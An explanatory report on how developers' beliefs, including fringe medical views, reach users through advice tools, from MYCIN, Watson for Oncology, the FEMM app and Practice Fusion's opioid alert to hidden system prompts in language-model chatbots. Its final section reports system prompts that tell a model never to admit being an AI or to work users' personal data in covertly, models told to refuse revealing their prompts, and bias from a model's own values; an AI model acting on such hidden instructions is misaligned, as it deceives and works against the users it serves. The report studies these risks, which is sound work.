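# Detecting a developer's fringe beliefs in AI health and advice tools

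## What does it mean for an advice tool to carry its developer's beliefs?

An advice tool is software that answers questions about what to do. Some advice tools follow fixed rules. For example, a nurse enters test results, and the program returns a drug and a dose. Many newer ones run on a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to write text of its own. People chat with these tools to ask whether they should see a doctor about a rash or whether they can stop taking a pill. The developer is whoever configures the tool that people use, which can be a large company, a small team or one person building on another company's model.

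Developers have opinions about the subjects on which their tools give advice. Where those opinions match what specialists think, it hardly matters how they got into the software. The difficult case is the fringe view, a claim that nearly all qualified specialists reject on the evidence. It differs from a minority view, which a substantial part of the specialists hold while most disagree, and from a contested view, on which specialists or official bodies are openly divided. (Where the line runs in a given case is a hard question of its own.)

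A tool carries its developer's fringe view if the view shows up in the tool's answers as a tilt, meaning a repeatable difference in one direction between its answers on one subject and a stated reference. One strange answer is not a tilt. A tool that keeps to the guidelines has no tilt, even if its developer privately holds odd opinions.

### The layers of a tool and who controls them

Older advice tools draw their answers from a rule base, a set of hand-written if-then rules. Whoever writes the rules controls the advice, and the rules can be read by anyone who can open the file that contains them.

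A tool built on a language model has several layers, which different people control. The bottom layer is the base model, the general language model on which the developer builds. Its answers depend on its weights, which are numbers set during training. The company that trained the base model controls the weights, and a small developer usually just picks a model from those available.

The developer can then add fine-tuning, a system prompt, and retrieval. Fine-tuning is further training on examples that the developer chooses, and it changes the model's weights. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model processes before the user's message and that the user usually cannot see. Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged and fetches documents from a collection that somebody approved beforehand, so that the model can base its answer on them (*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in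 Clinical Practice*, 2025).

Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that outsiders configure and share, show how much of this a single person can control. According to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*, the creator writes instructions that apply to every conversation, uploads up to 20 reference files of up to 512 MB each, and turns web search on or off. The creator also recommends a model, though the user may pick another, but cannot fine-tune it. So the creator controls the system prompt and much of the retrieval, while OpenAI controls the weights.

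### An invented example: the statin coach

Suppose three people build a heart-health chatbot that answers questions about diet, exercise, blood pressure and medication. They sincerely believe that statins, the widely used cholesterol-lowering drugs, do more harm than good for almost everyone who takes them. One of them watched his father struggle with muscle pain while on statins.

Their view is fringe on the evidence. *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels* (Reith, Blackwell and colleagues, 2026) reports an expert consensus that the proven benefits of statins far outweigh the known risks. If 10,000 people with existing vascular disease take an effective statin for five years, about 1,000 will typically avoid a major vascular event. Among 10,000 people at raised risk who have not yet had such an event, about 500 will. Over the same period, statins cause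 about five cases of serious muscle disease per 10,000 people. Milder muscle symptoms affect about 1% more people than they otherwise would, mostly in the first year. Diabetes diagnoses also rise, largely among people who were already close to the threshold.

Scepticism about statins is more defensible on some narrower questions, such as whether healthy people over 70 should start them. The Medical Letter's *In Brief* (2026) summarises STAREE, a randomised trial in healthy adults of 70 and older, in which atorvastatin, a common statin, lowered the risk of a primary cardiovascular event by 30% over a median of 5.9 years. The drug did not, however, lengthen life free of dementia and lasting disability, according to *Atorvastatin Reduced the Risk of Major Cardiovascular Events in People over 70*, Khusainov's (2026) report from the cardiology congress where the investigators presented the trial.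 Demasi (2026), in *What do statins really offer the over 70s?*, uses the same trial to argue that statins helped this group live neither longer nor better. A coach that gave this argument to a healthy 74-year-old would be taking part in a debate. But the three developers also want their coach to discourage statins in heart attack survivors, whom this debate does not cover.

Their belief could sit in any of four places:

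- One rule. In a rule-based version, a line might state that if the user takes a statin and reports muscle pain, the advice is to stop the statin. Every other rule, on smoking or salt or blood pressure, could be orthodox.
- One sentence in the system prompt, such as "Bear in mind that for most people the harms of statins outweigh the benefits." It takes a few seconds to type.
- 2,000 training examples. The team writes questions and model answers in the tone it wants and fine-tunes the base model on them. Perhaps 150 of them touch on statins. None of these needs to contain a false statement, so long as they all dwell on side effects and none mentions the heart attacks that the drug prevents. Once training is over, the belief no longer exists as a sentence anywhere in the tool, only as changes spread across the weights.
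- A list of approved websites. The team restricts retrieval to forty sites that it trusts, and on this subject it trusts people who agree with it. The model may then summarise those sites quite faithfully.

A user would have trouble telling these four coaches apart. Someone with access to the developer's files could easily spot the rule and the sentence, which are written in plain words. The belief is harder to spot in the training examples and the website list, because each item may look harmless on its own.

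### Five causes of the same bad answer

A 61-year-old man who had a heart attack last spring asks a chatbot whether he can stop taking his atorvastatin because his legs ache. The chatbot says he probably can. It could have come to give that answer in at least five different ways.

The reply the man got could be ordinary model error. Language models sometimes produce fluent claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call confabulations in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. In their example, a model asked for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug, sometimes gives the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D, even though its instructions are identical. If the man's reply was a confabulation, he might well get a different one by asking again.

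A slant inherited from the base model would be more consistent than confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish confabulation from cases in which a model is consistently wrong because its training data contained errors, such as common misconceptions. A base model could have picked up alarming claims about statins before the developer chose it, and the developer may have no opinion about statins.

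The developer may also have a financial motive. Someone who sells a cholesterol supplement, for example, has a reason to want people to stop taking their tablets. A fourth possibility is deliberate disinformation, in which the developer knows the advice is false and builds it into the tool anyway, as researchers have done experimentally with hidden system prompts. Finally, the developer may sincerely believe that the man is better off without the drug, as the three builders of the statin coach do.

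Two simple comparisons can help separate a developer's beliefs from arbitrary error and from a slant inherited from the base model. If the error is arbitrary, the answers vary when you repeat the question many times. An inherited slant should remain when you ask the base model the same question without the developer's prompt, examples and documents. Neither comparison is conclusive. A sentence in the system prompt might sway only six answers in ten, which looks like random error until somebody counts. A team might also have picked its base model because it liked what the model wrote about statins, in which case the inherited slant would reflect the team's beliefs too.

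Questioning the tool in this way can't separate the last three causes, though. A salesman, a liar and a believer can all write the same sentence in the system prompt, and the tool will then give the same answers. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside those answers about what the developer knows and earns. The causes also overlap in practice, since people who believe in a supplement often sell it.

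### Why a sincere belief is hard to notice

Start with consistency. The method that Farquhar and colleagues propose for catching confabulations is to sample several answers to one question, group them by meaning and compute the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers split evenly between "stop" and "continue", H is log 2, or about 0.69. If all ten amount to "stop", H is zero, which is the best possible score. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends the method as a safety gate for clinical use, on the reasoning that agreement between samples makes an answer more trustworthy. For confabulations this is sensible. A statin coach with a firmly installed belief would pass the gate every time. Farquhar himself made the general point when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the work: the method will not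 catch consistent mistakes, and the most dangerous failures come from a system that is "confident and systematic".

The coach also writes well, because its base model does, and much of what it writes is true. It can cite official documents even when its advice is misleading. Besides the known effects on muscles and diabetes, Reith and colleagues collected 66 further side effects from statin product labels and checked them against 19 double-blind trials with 123,940 participants. For 62 of the 66, they found no statistically significant excess among people taking the drug. The unsupported entries include depression, sleep disturbance and cognitive impairment. A coach that warns of cognitive impairment and refers the user to the label quotes the label correctly but still misleads the user. An auditor who only checked whether the tool cites official sources would miss this.

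The team means well. Nobody takes a payment or plans a deception, so a search for a motive finds nothing. When the three test their coach, they compare its answers with what they themselves think is right, so the statin answers pass. They are also sincere in including the usual disclaimer, which tells the user to talk to a doctor before changing any medication. The likely harm is still serious. Reith and colleagues warn that unreliable information about side effects may lead people who would benefit from a statin to refuse it or stop early, with potentially life-threatening consequences.

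### How many such tools there are, and what researchers have measured

Individuals and small teams have built thousands of health tools. For *Do No Harm?* (2026), Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood searched OpenAI's GPT Store with 171 medical keywords on 20–22 January 2026. They collected 9,245 custom GPTs and kept 6,233 after discarding the irrelevant ones by hand. Of these, 3,346 were their developer's only medical GPT, while one developer had published 690. The store gave no information about the developers' expertise. 5,334 of the GPTs had fewer than 100 conversations, and 15 had more than 100,000.

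That store is now closing. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* lists 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for custom GPTs in Enterprise workspaces. According to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, the transition applies to all ChatGPT plans, though dates may differ. The replacement, plugins, also bundles reusable instructions with reference files, so creators still control the same layers.

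Ogundoyin and colleagues tested 1,500 of the GPTs: the 1,000 with the most conversations, 250 from the middle of the range and 250 from the bottom. They asked each GPT an exam-style diagnostic question five times and computed four scores.

| Score | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | Marks from 0 to 1 that another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gives for consistency with the question, factual accuracy, completeness, reliability of citations and soundness of inference | 25.13% of GPTs scored 0.8 or lower; the mean was 0.92 |
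| BARTScore | The log-probability that a smaller language model, BART, assigns to the answer given the question; closer to zero means a better fit | 37.27% reached −3.5 or better |
| Semantic entropy | Uncertainty in producing the answer; lower means steadier | 59.87% scored below 2 |
| Cosine similarity | Closeness in meaning between answer and question, from 0 to 1 | 41.07% scored below 0.4 |

Some of these figures need to be read with care. The introduction to *Do No Harm?* gives 41.07% as the share that reached 0.4 in cosine similarity, but the breakdown by popularity adds up only if 41.07% is the share that fell below 0.4. The entropy score is calculated from the probabilities of individual word fragments in a single answer, so it differs from the score that Farquhar and colleagues devised. Ogundoyin and colleagues also state that they worked without such probabilities, so it is unclear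 how they obtained the score. G-Eval is the most useful of the four measures, and human reviewers who checked 300 of the GPTs agreed with the automated scoring in at least 90% of cases. However, five GPTs scored zero on G-Eval because they declined to give medical advice, which is not really an error.

The statin coach would probably do well on all this. Its developers have no unusual opinions about how to diagnose a patient in an exam question, and its answers would come mostly from the base model anyway. A fringe view about one class of drugs shows up only when somebody asks about those drugs.

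Ogundoyin and colleagues also looked for misuse by developers. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to give each GPT a risk score for breaches of OpenAI's usage policies, based on its name, description and suggested opening questions. A clustering procedure put the boundary between compliant and non-compliant GPTs at 0.45, and 49.8% of the sample scored above it. The four categories of breach were health consultation, scams, privacy violations and illicit activity, with none for fringe belief. The scam category comes nearest, since it covers messages that sell or endorse unproven treatments, chiefly for profit, but the statin team sells nothing and endorses only ordinary measures such as walking and eating vegetables. Its coach might still score above 0.45 just for offering advice on medication, but so might a coach with orthodox views.

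Among the 1,000 most-used GPTs, the more accurate ones were not noticeably more used or better reviewed. The correlation between G-Eval score and number of conversations was −0.03, and the correlations between the four scores and the numbers of positive or negative reviews all lay between −0.05 and 0.08. If users overlook plain errors in diagnosis, there is little reason to expect them to notice a well-phrased bias about statins.

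*Generative AI's healthcare professional role creep* (Chu, Modi and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier survey of the same store, which examined what the tools disclose about themselves. In September 2024 the researchers found 1,055 health-related GPTs, of which 624 had a professional title such as "therapist", "doctor" or "nurse" in the name or description. None appeared on the American, European or Australian lists of approved medical devices, although a tool that only gives information may not need approval. The researchers then asked the ten most-used GPTs about their purpose, audience, regulatory status, research evidence, instructions and reference files. Two replied that they could not share any of this, including "Therapist • Psychologist", which had over 200,000 conversations, about 55% of the total for all 1,055. The other eight could cite no specific research to support their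 safety.

When a GPT refuses to reveal its system prompt, users can't see what instructions shape its advice. The refusal is poor evidence of a fringe view, because the developer may only want to stop others from copying the prompt. Chu and colleagues did not test whether any of the GPTs gave accurate advice.

Small developers also reach people through ordinary app stores, sometimes on a far larger scale. Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025), in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, examined Health Tracker: BP Monitor, an Android app from the Hong Kong company Z APPs with an estimated 5 million or more downloads and an average rating of 4.4 out of 5. Its "AI Doctor" runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 and presents itself as a specialist. Reviewers held three test conversations with it, and two physicians assessed the replies. In one conversation, the reviewer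 described breathlessness, chest pain, anxiety and nausea after a long flight. The app suggested jet lag and recommended rest, fluids and light exercise. The physicians judged that the symptoms could mean a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and that the right advice was to get medical help at once.

This advice is dangerous, but nothing suggests that the developer holds a theory about jet lag. Carelessness with a general-purpose model explains the advice well enough, and three conversations are too few to show whether the error is persistent.

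None of the three studies measured fringe views specifically, so the share of advice tools that carry one is unknown. Chu and colleagues come closest, noting among their limitations that searches for "naturopath" and "homeopath", which they had not included in their search terms, also return custom GPTs, but they give no count.

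## How did the opinions of a few people enter rule-based tools and hand-made training cases?

There is no survey of fringe views to draw on, so the evidence has to come from individual tools whose development someone documented. Some of the best-documented tools are older than today's chatbots. They run on rules or learned from cases that doctors wrote by hand, and you can trace an opinion from the person who held it to the advice on the screen.

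### From an interview to a rule

The builders of early medical advice tools used the term "knowledge engineering" for putting a specialist's know-how into a program. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built the classic example, MYCIN, at Stanford University in the 1970s to help doctors identify the bacteria causing a serious infection and choose antibiotics. Its few hundred rules came from a small group of specialists.

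The work began with an interview. A programmer went through a patient's case with a specialist and asked what he concluded at each point, and why. Suppose he said that round bacteria which hold the Gram stain, a laboratory dye, and grow in chains are probably streptococci. The programmer would turn this into an if-then statement:

IF the organism is gram-positive, is round, and grows in chains, THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus.

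The number is a certainty factor, which rates how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The builders got it from the interview too, by asking the specialist how sure he was on a scale of one to ten and converting an answer of seven to 0.7. They did not calculate it from how many such bacteria turn out to be streptococci.

When two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, MYCIN combined them as

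x + y(1 − x)

A second rule with a factor of 0.4 would therefore raise the factor for streptococcus from 0.7 to 0.82. If the specialist had answered four instead of seven, the result would have been 0.64. The doctor at the terminal could not tell how much of the conclusion depended on one person's answer to one question.

A doctor who doubted a conclusion could ask MYCIN to display the rules behind it, which is more than most chatbots offer. But the rule doesn't show whether the 0.7 rests on a published trial, a textbook or the specialist's memory of his own patients, or whether a colleague would have said 0.4. A programmer can note the specialist's name and reasons beside the rule, but the program doesn't use them in its reasoning. In the statin coach's rule base, the rule telling people with muscle pain to stop their statin would look just as authoritative as the one telling them to stop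 smoking.

The usual checks can miss a fringe belief written into a tool's rules. *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool* (Keikes, Medlock and colleagues, 2018) describes two of these checks. Verification tests whether each rule gives the specified output. In validation, clinicians compare the tool's output with their own assessment of a set of cases. A fringe rule passes verification because it does what its author specified, and it passes validation if the clinicians share the author's view. It may also stay in place for a long time, since updating such a tool by hand takes months to years.

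### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology learned from cases in which doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, a leading New York cancer hospital, described patients and chose treatments for them. It then used those choices to advise on new patients, sorting treatments into recommended (green), for consideration (orange) and not recommended (red).

Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a reprint of a 2017 investigation by the health news outlet STAT, describes a training session on bladder cancer. Five IBM engineers and three oncologists had to decide what Watson should recommend when the cancer persists through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon noted that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. Another option was more chemotherapy combined with radiation, but the radiation oncologist pointed out that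 there wasn't a trial behind every decision, so it was hard to know what deserved green. The doctors had to choose colours anyway, and a green based on their experience looked the same as one based on large trials.

The trainers were open about their influence. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called it "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that vast experience is the next best thing to a randomised trial. He wanted doctors who rarely see a given cancer to benefit from that experience. His argument for relying on specialists is reasonable, provided that the doctors using the tool know whose judgement it reflects.

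Many users of Watson did not realize that its recommendations came entirely from the training in New York. The medical director of thoracic oncology at a Florida hospital that used it told reporters that it was like "a worldwide consultation". The chief executive of a New Jersey hospital group believed that its database showed how clinicians around the world treated colon cancer. Watson searched the medical literature only to find studies to display alongside a recommendation that the training had already determined. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean breast surgeon, found that it sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. He normally reserved taxanes for patients whose cancer had spread there, and the supporting study was about those patients.

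IBM's own staff had doubts. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes slides that Andrew Norden, then a deputy chief health officer at IBM Watson Health, presented in June and July 2017, and which circulated widely among the division's management. According to the slides, one or two doctors had trained the system for each type of cancer, using "synthetic" cases, meaning patients they had made up. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and IBM chose these numbers without statistical advice. The slides also described the hospital's recommendations as departing from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), a standard American reference, and sometimes reflecting an "unconventional interpretation of evidence".

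The most alarming example in the slides concerned a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Watson recommended chemotherapy plus bevacizumab, a drug whose label warns that it can cause fatal haemorrhage and should not be given to patients with serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed the recommendation was part of system testing and that no real patient had received it. An oncologist would be unlikely to defend that recommendation, so the example is better evidence of thin training than of an unusual opinion.

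Memorial Sloan Kettering, rather than IBM, defended the invented cases. The hospital told STAT that the team had begun with historical patients in 2014, and that IBM had then found synthetic ones more suitable. It argued that standards of care change quickly, so old records reflect old standards, and that invented patients can cover a wider range of treatments than its real patients received. This argument has some merit, since the record of a patient treated in 2009 can't show how to use a drug approved in 2015. However, an invented patient never recovers or dies, so no outcome can show that the doctor who wrote the case was wrong. Even where the trainers used real patients, they did not train Watson on how those patients had fared. In its own statement, IBM pointed to 11 software releases in the past year, which had added national guidelines for several cancers.

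Norden suggested in his slides that Watson be based on standard guidelines and that Memorial Sloan Kettering label its own approaches as such. This would have restored some of the missing information. Disclosure rules for clinical decision software have since called for similar information from developers. STAT could not establish whether IBM ever acted on Norden's suggestion.

### What the agreement studies measured

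Most published research on Watson measured concordance, the share of patients for whom its advice matched that of local doctors. These doctors usually formed a tumour board, a panel of specialists who meet to decide on treatment. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* collects results from India, Thailand and China. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* adds results from a hospital in Shanghai, and Scientific American reports an unpublished comparison from Denmark.

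| Place | Cancer | Agreement with local doctors |
|---|---|---|
| India | Breast | 93% |
| India | Lung | 96.4% |
| India | Colon | 81.0% |
| India | Rectal | 92.7% |
| Thailand, past cases | Nine types | 81% overall, from 56% (cervical) to 94% (rectal) |
| Thailand, new cases | Nine types | 80% overall, from 63% (ovarian) to 95% (colon) |
| China | Breast | 79.0% |
| China | Lung | 96.9% |
| Shanghai | Colorectal, 250 patients | 91% |
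| Denmark | Not specified | About 33% |

The usual way of counting agreement with Watson for Oncology is generous. In *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021) pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients and counted a match if Watson listed the board's choice as either "recommended" or "for consideration". The more treatments Watson lists in those two categories, the easier it is to match one. In *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer*, agreement among 175 patients was 66.9% on this count, but Watson rated only 44.0% of the boards' choices "recommended".

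Agreement was also lower in harder cases, where a doctor is most likely to want advice. Among those 175 patients, it fell from 87.5% at stage I to 47.1% at stage IV. An earlier Indian study of 638 breast cancer patients, which the cancer education charity ecancer reported, found 90% agreement overall, but nearly 80% for cancer that had not spread and 45% for cancer that had. The last two figures can't average to 90%, so they probably count only the top category. The lead investigator explained that opinions diverge more in complicated cases.

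The agreement score measures how far the doctors who trained Watson and those on the tumour board share a way of practising, so even a perfect score would not show that the advice was right. Suppose that Watson and the board both recommend a drug for every patient, and a later trial proves the drug useless. Their agreement would be perfect even though the advice was wrong in every case. If Watson's trainers then dropped the drug before the board did, Watson's advice would improve but its score would fall to zero.

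The reasons for disagreement support this. In China the main reason was cost. In South Korea the national insurance system did not cover the treatment that Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. The Danish oncologists complained that Watson gave American studies too much weight, while a hospital executive in Taiwan, where doctors use the same guidelines as Americans, expected its advice to be useful. Norden's slides described IBM's own studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely".

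Keikes and colleagues ran a more informative test, in which they also invented patients but used them to examine Watson rather than train it. They listed every characteristic, such as the tumour's stage, that can change treatment after colon cancer surgery under the Dutch guideline, and combined the values into 190 cases. A case got a red flag if Watson recommended chemotherapy that the Dutch guideline does not call for, and an orange flag if Watson only offered it for consideration. Red flags went to 69 cases (36%), orange flags to 96 (51%) and no flag to 25 (13%). When the researchers compared the same answers with the NCCN guidelines, no case got a flag.

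So Watson showed a strong tilt when compared with the Dutch reference but, by this measure, none when compared with the American one. This result doesn't refute Norden's slides, because the test covered only one cancer and flagged only chemotherapy that went beyond the guideline.

None of this amounts to a fringe belief. Memorial Sloan Kettering's specialists are among the most respected in their field, and where they disagreed with colleagues elsewhere, the evidence was often thin enough to allow it. But Watson spread their idiosyncrasies as far as Mongolia, where a hospital in the capital had no oncologists and its doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Their patients may well have been better off than before, since generalists had treated them until then, but a doctor without specialist training would have struggled to recognise an odd recommendation. If the one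 or two trainers for some cancer had held a fringe view, it would have reached the hospital in the same way.

### The FEMM fertility app

FEMM (Fertility Education and Medical Management) is a free app from the FEMM Foundation in the United States. Women use it to track their periods and ovulation, and to try to conceive or avoid pregnancy. They enter details such as bleeding, temperature, cervical mucus and mood, and the app flags irregular patterns that may need a doctor's attention. In Aleteia's *An interview with Anna Halpine, CEO of the FEMM Foundation* (2019), Halpine mentions a user who went to a FEMM doctor after such a warning. People had to decide which patterns trigger a warning and write the health information that comes with the app.

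On 30 May 2019 The Guardian reported who these people were and who paid for their work. Catholic World Report's *FEMM fertility app CEO says women have the right to understand* (2019) summarises the findings and FEMM's reply. The Chiaroscuro Foundation, whose chairman Sean Fieler has backed anti-abortion politicians and causes, gave FEMM between $350,000 and $1 million a year from 2015 to 2017, which was most of its operating budget. FEMM's medical claims came from the Reproductive Health Research Institute, an organisation with addresses in New York and Santiago, Chile. Neither of the two physicians leading it was licensed to practise in the United States. The Guardian based its case on funding, advisers and licences as well as what the app told its users, and its reporters did not need access to the software.

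According to The Guardian, the app's literature cast doubt on the safety and efficacy of hormonal contraception and presented learning one's cycle as a safer, natural way to avoid pregnancy. The magazine BUST quoted an entry from FEMM's online FAQ in which a woman asks whether it is good to take hormonal birth control for irregular cycles. FEMM answered no, because the pills "disrupt or suppress natural hormone production". The pill does suppress those hormones, which is how it prevents ovulation, but this does not show that it is bad for the woman taking it. An obstetrician from the American College of Obstetrics and Gynecology told The Guardian that the pill is standard in women's health care.

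BUST complained that FEMM did not clearly present itself as opposed to birth control. It marketed itself as a period and ovulation tracker, and a user had little reason to look up its main donor. Glenza (2019), in *Anti-abortion group uses US federal grants to push controversial fertility app*, reported that FEMM's leaders had repeatedly refused to tell The Guardian how effective it was as a contraceptive. By then the app had over 400,000 downloads and was a prominent part of a family-planning programme for which Obria, a network of crisis pregnancy centres, had won $1.7 million a year in federal money.

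Halpine answered that FEMM is "a science and evidence based program", that women have a right to know how their bodies work, and that FEMM has never commented on abortion. On the advisers, she said that FEMM works with researchers and providers around the world. FEMM's website also listed doctors in the United States.

An article in Catholic World Report also objected to the Guardian's figure of about 75% for the effectiveness of fertility awareness, the practice of timing sex by bodily signs. It called the figure outdated because methods differ. That criticism is fair. The Guttmacher Institute's *Fertility Tracking Must Be Grounded In Evidence And Reproductive Justice* gives pregnancy rates of 2 to 7 per 100 users a year for the best-supported methods, Sensiplan and Marquette, comparable to the pill's. Most other methods have rates closer to those of condoms or diaphragms. The article was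 less reliable on the pill's cancer risks, listing cervical cancer as both more and less likely among users.

Fertility awareness is therefore not a fringe practice. Henderson (2026), in *Right-Wingers Love Fertility Awareness. Reproductive Health Advocates Need To Stop Dismissing It*, makes the same point while criticising many of its promoters. A moral objection to contraception isn't a fringe view in the sense used here either, because it isn't a claim about medical evidence. The problem arises when people who object on moral grounds also write the safety information. FEMM's warnings had some basis, because hormonal contraception has real side effects. But The Guardian described a one-sided account of those risks, closer to the statin coach's training examples than to a false statement that anyone could look up and refute.

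FEMM is still active. At a United Nations side event it held with the Holy See on 18 March 2026, Halpine said that the app was available in over 16 languages and that FEMM's telehealth service operated in 43 US states. The automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Beyond band-aids* (2026), also records the Holy See's representative calling contraception at best a way to manage the symptoms of hormonal disorders. FEMM's allies, at least, now state their position openly. American policy has meanwhile moved in their direction. According to Henderson, the Trump administration treats fertility awareness as the only acceptable form of contraception.

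### Practice Fusion's opioid alert

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free software for keeping patient records and earned money partly from drug companies. From July 2016 to spring 2019 the software included an alert about pain. The company later admitted how the alert came about, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020) sets out its rules in unusual detail:

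- The first prompt encouraged the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10.
- If a patient had two or more scores of at least 4 within three months, or a diagnosis of chronic pain, the software suggested a longer questionnaire about the pain.
- If a patient scored at least 4 twice within four months, or had chronic pain and a completed questionnaire, the software told the doctor to make a follow-up plan and offered a menu of nine options.

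One of the nine items on the menu was opioid therapy, with extended-release opioids mentioned in brackets. These are strong, highly addictive painkillers, which doctors are supposed to reserve for severe, continuous pain that other treatments cannot control. The menu listed them no differently from physiotherapy and paracetamol, even for patients with moderate pain who had never taken an opioid.

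The drug maker's marketing staff had asked for that entry. In a separate case, the U.S. Department of Justice identified the company as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. Purdue's contract with Practice Fusion was worth $959,700. In January 2016, Purdue's director of online marketing proposed a box for doctors to tick when they started a patient on an extended-release opioid. A few days later, a Practice Fusion sales director who was not a physician sent back a draft that listed these opioids among the treatment options. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience of treating pain or prescribing such drugs, approved the change.

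In March 2016, during the design work, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published guidelines that advised doctors to prefer other treatments to opioids for chronic pain and, if they did prescribe opioids, to start with immediate-release ones. Both companies read the guidelines and left these recommendations out of the design.

The alert appeared about 230 million times. Doctors who received it prescribed extended-release opioids more often than those who did not, although the *Statement of Facts* doesn't give the size of the difference. Practice Fusion's own figures from December 2016 showed that only 39.17% of patients on these drugs reported less pain, the lowest share for any treatment it compared. The programme continued for more than two years.

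This worked the same way as MYCIN's terminal and Watson's training room. A few people decided which advice should follow from which facts, and the doctor saw only the result. The menu didn't mention a brand, and the contract even included a promise to follow national guidelines. The motive was different, and the evidence for it was in the company's emails. Practice Fusion had calculated that the drug maker would earn back between 5.8 and 7.8 times its outlay, and the sales director told colleagues to leave this figure out of the written proposal. Staff on the project defined success as more prescriptions. A pain specialist who sincerely believed in these drugs could have added the same words to the menu, and there would have been no such emails.

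Practice Fusion paid $145 million to settle the criminal and civil cases, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The civil settlement also covered allegations about thirteen other alerts that drug companies had sponsored. Under the agreement, an independent body had to approve any sponsored alert before Practice Fusion could switch it on. An alert that reflected only its author's convictions would have had no sponsor, so it would not have needed that approval.

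## How much can a hidden system prompt change the advice?

A developer who builds on a language model can type one sentence into the system prompt, and that sentence can affect every answer on its subject, however the user words the question. By comparison, MYCIN's builders needed a rule for each kind of case, and Practice Fusion's staff took months to design their alert.

### How a model processes the system prompt

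A language model works on one long piece of text. The chat software puts the system prompt at the top, followed by the conversation so far and the user's newest message, with markers that show who wrote each part. The model then produces its answer one word fragment at a time, each time calculating how probable every possible next fragment is, given all the text before it. If s is the system prompt, u is the conversation and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the first fragments of an answer, the probability that the answer begins this way is

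P(w₁ | s, u) × P(w₂ | s, u, w₁) × P(w₃ | s, u, w₁, w₂)

The system prompt appears in every factor. The software also sends it again with each new message, so it influences the twentieth answer in a conversation as well as the first.

This is why the statin team would not have to foresee what people will ask. In a rule base, a rule about muscle pain doesn't apply when a user says her tablets make her tired, so somebody has to write another rule about tiredness. A sentence in the system prompt saying that the harms of statins outweigh the benefits applies to both complaints. It should matter much less when she asks about salt, because the model has also learned in training which parts of a text are relevant to each other.

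Companies also train their models to rank instructions by where they come from. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, describe the usual order, from highest priority to lowest: the system prompt, the user's messages, the model's own earlier output, and content returned by web pages or other tools. A company such as OpenAI puts its own rules above those of the developers who build on its models. If a user asks the statin coach to forget its opinions and stick to the guidelines, that request therefore ranks below the developers' sentence.

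The same information can affect a model's answers more when it is in the system prompt than when it is in the user's message. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) told six commercial models that they were talking to a member of some demographic group, such as a Christian, and then asked for a description of a group. They put the information about the user in either the system prompt or the user's message. Across 50 groups, all six models gave more biased descriptions when the information was in the system prompt, and the gap was larger for larger models. In a second experiment, the models ranked groups in 40 scenarios about allocating resources, and putting the information in the system prompt could again move the rankings further from the baseline. Neither experiment involved medical beliefs, so they don't show whether placement has the same effect on health advice.

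Models don't always follow a system prompt. *Position is Power* cites earlier findings that they struggle to enforce complicated constraints, particularly in long conversations. The prompt's wording also matters. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested whether recent Claude models' own values skew their answers. Adding the system prompt that Anthropic publishes for its chat product cut the measured bias of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 by more than half. A plain instruction not to be biased reduced bias in Opus 4.5 and 4.6 but had little effect on 4.7. None of the prompts made the models' written reasoning more transparent about the remaining bias.

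### Why users cannot see it

The chat window doesn't display the system prompt. Most companies keep theirs confidential, and some instruct the model to refuse when a user asks for it. Microsoft has suggested that developers tell their chatbots to decline such requests because the rules are "confidential and permanent".

Developers keep system prompts secret for fear of being copied, and also for safety, since someone who knows a rule's exact wording can look for ways around it. But secrecy may also mean that no one knows all of a tool's instructions. *Position is Power* points out that a small developer adds instructions without seeing those the model's maker has placed above them, and that the user sees neither.

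A developer can also change the prompt at any time without retraining the model or notifying anyone. The statin coach could give orthodox advice one day and discourage statins the next, and a returning user would probably not realise that the developer had changed the prompt.

In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined the system prompts of 88 commercial products, including chatbots, coding assistants and search tools. They classified 3,249 instructions as either protecting users or working against them. About 99% of the products had at least one protective instruction, and roughly 40% had at least one that worked against users. One prompt required the model never to admit to being an AI, and another required it to work the user's personal information into its answers without explaining where it came from.

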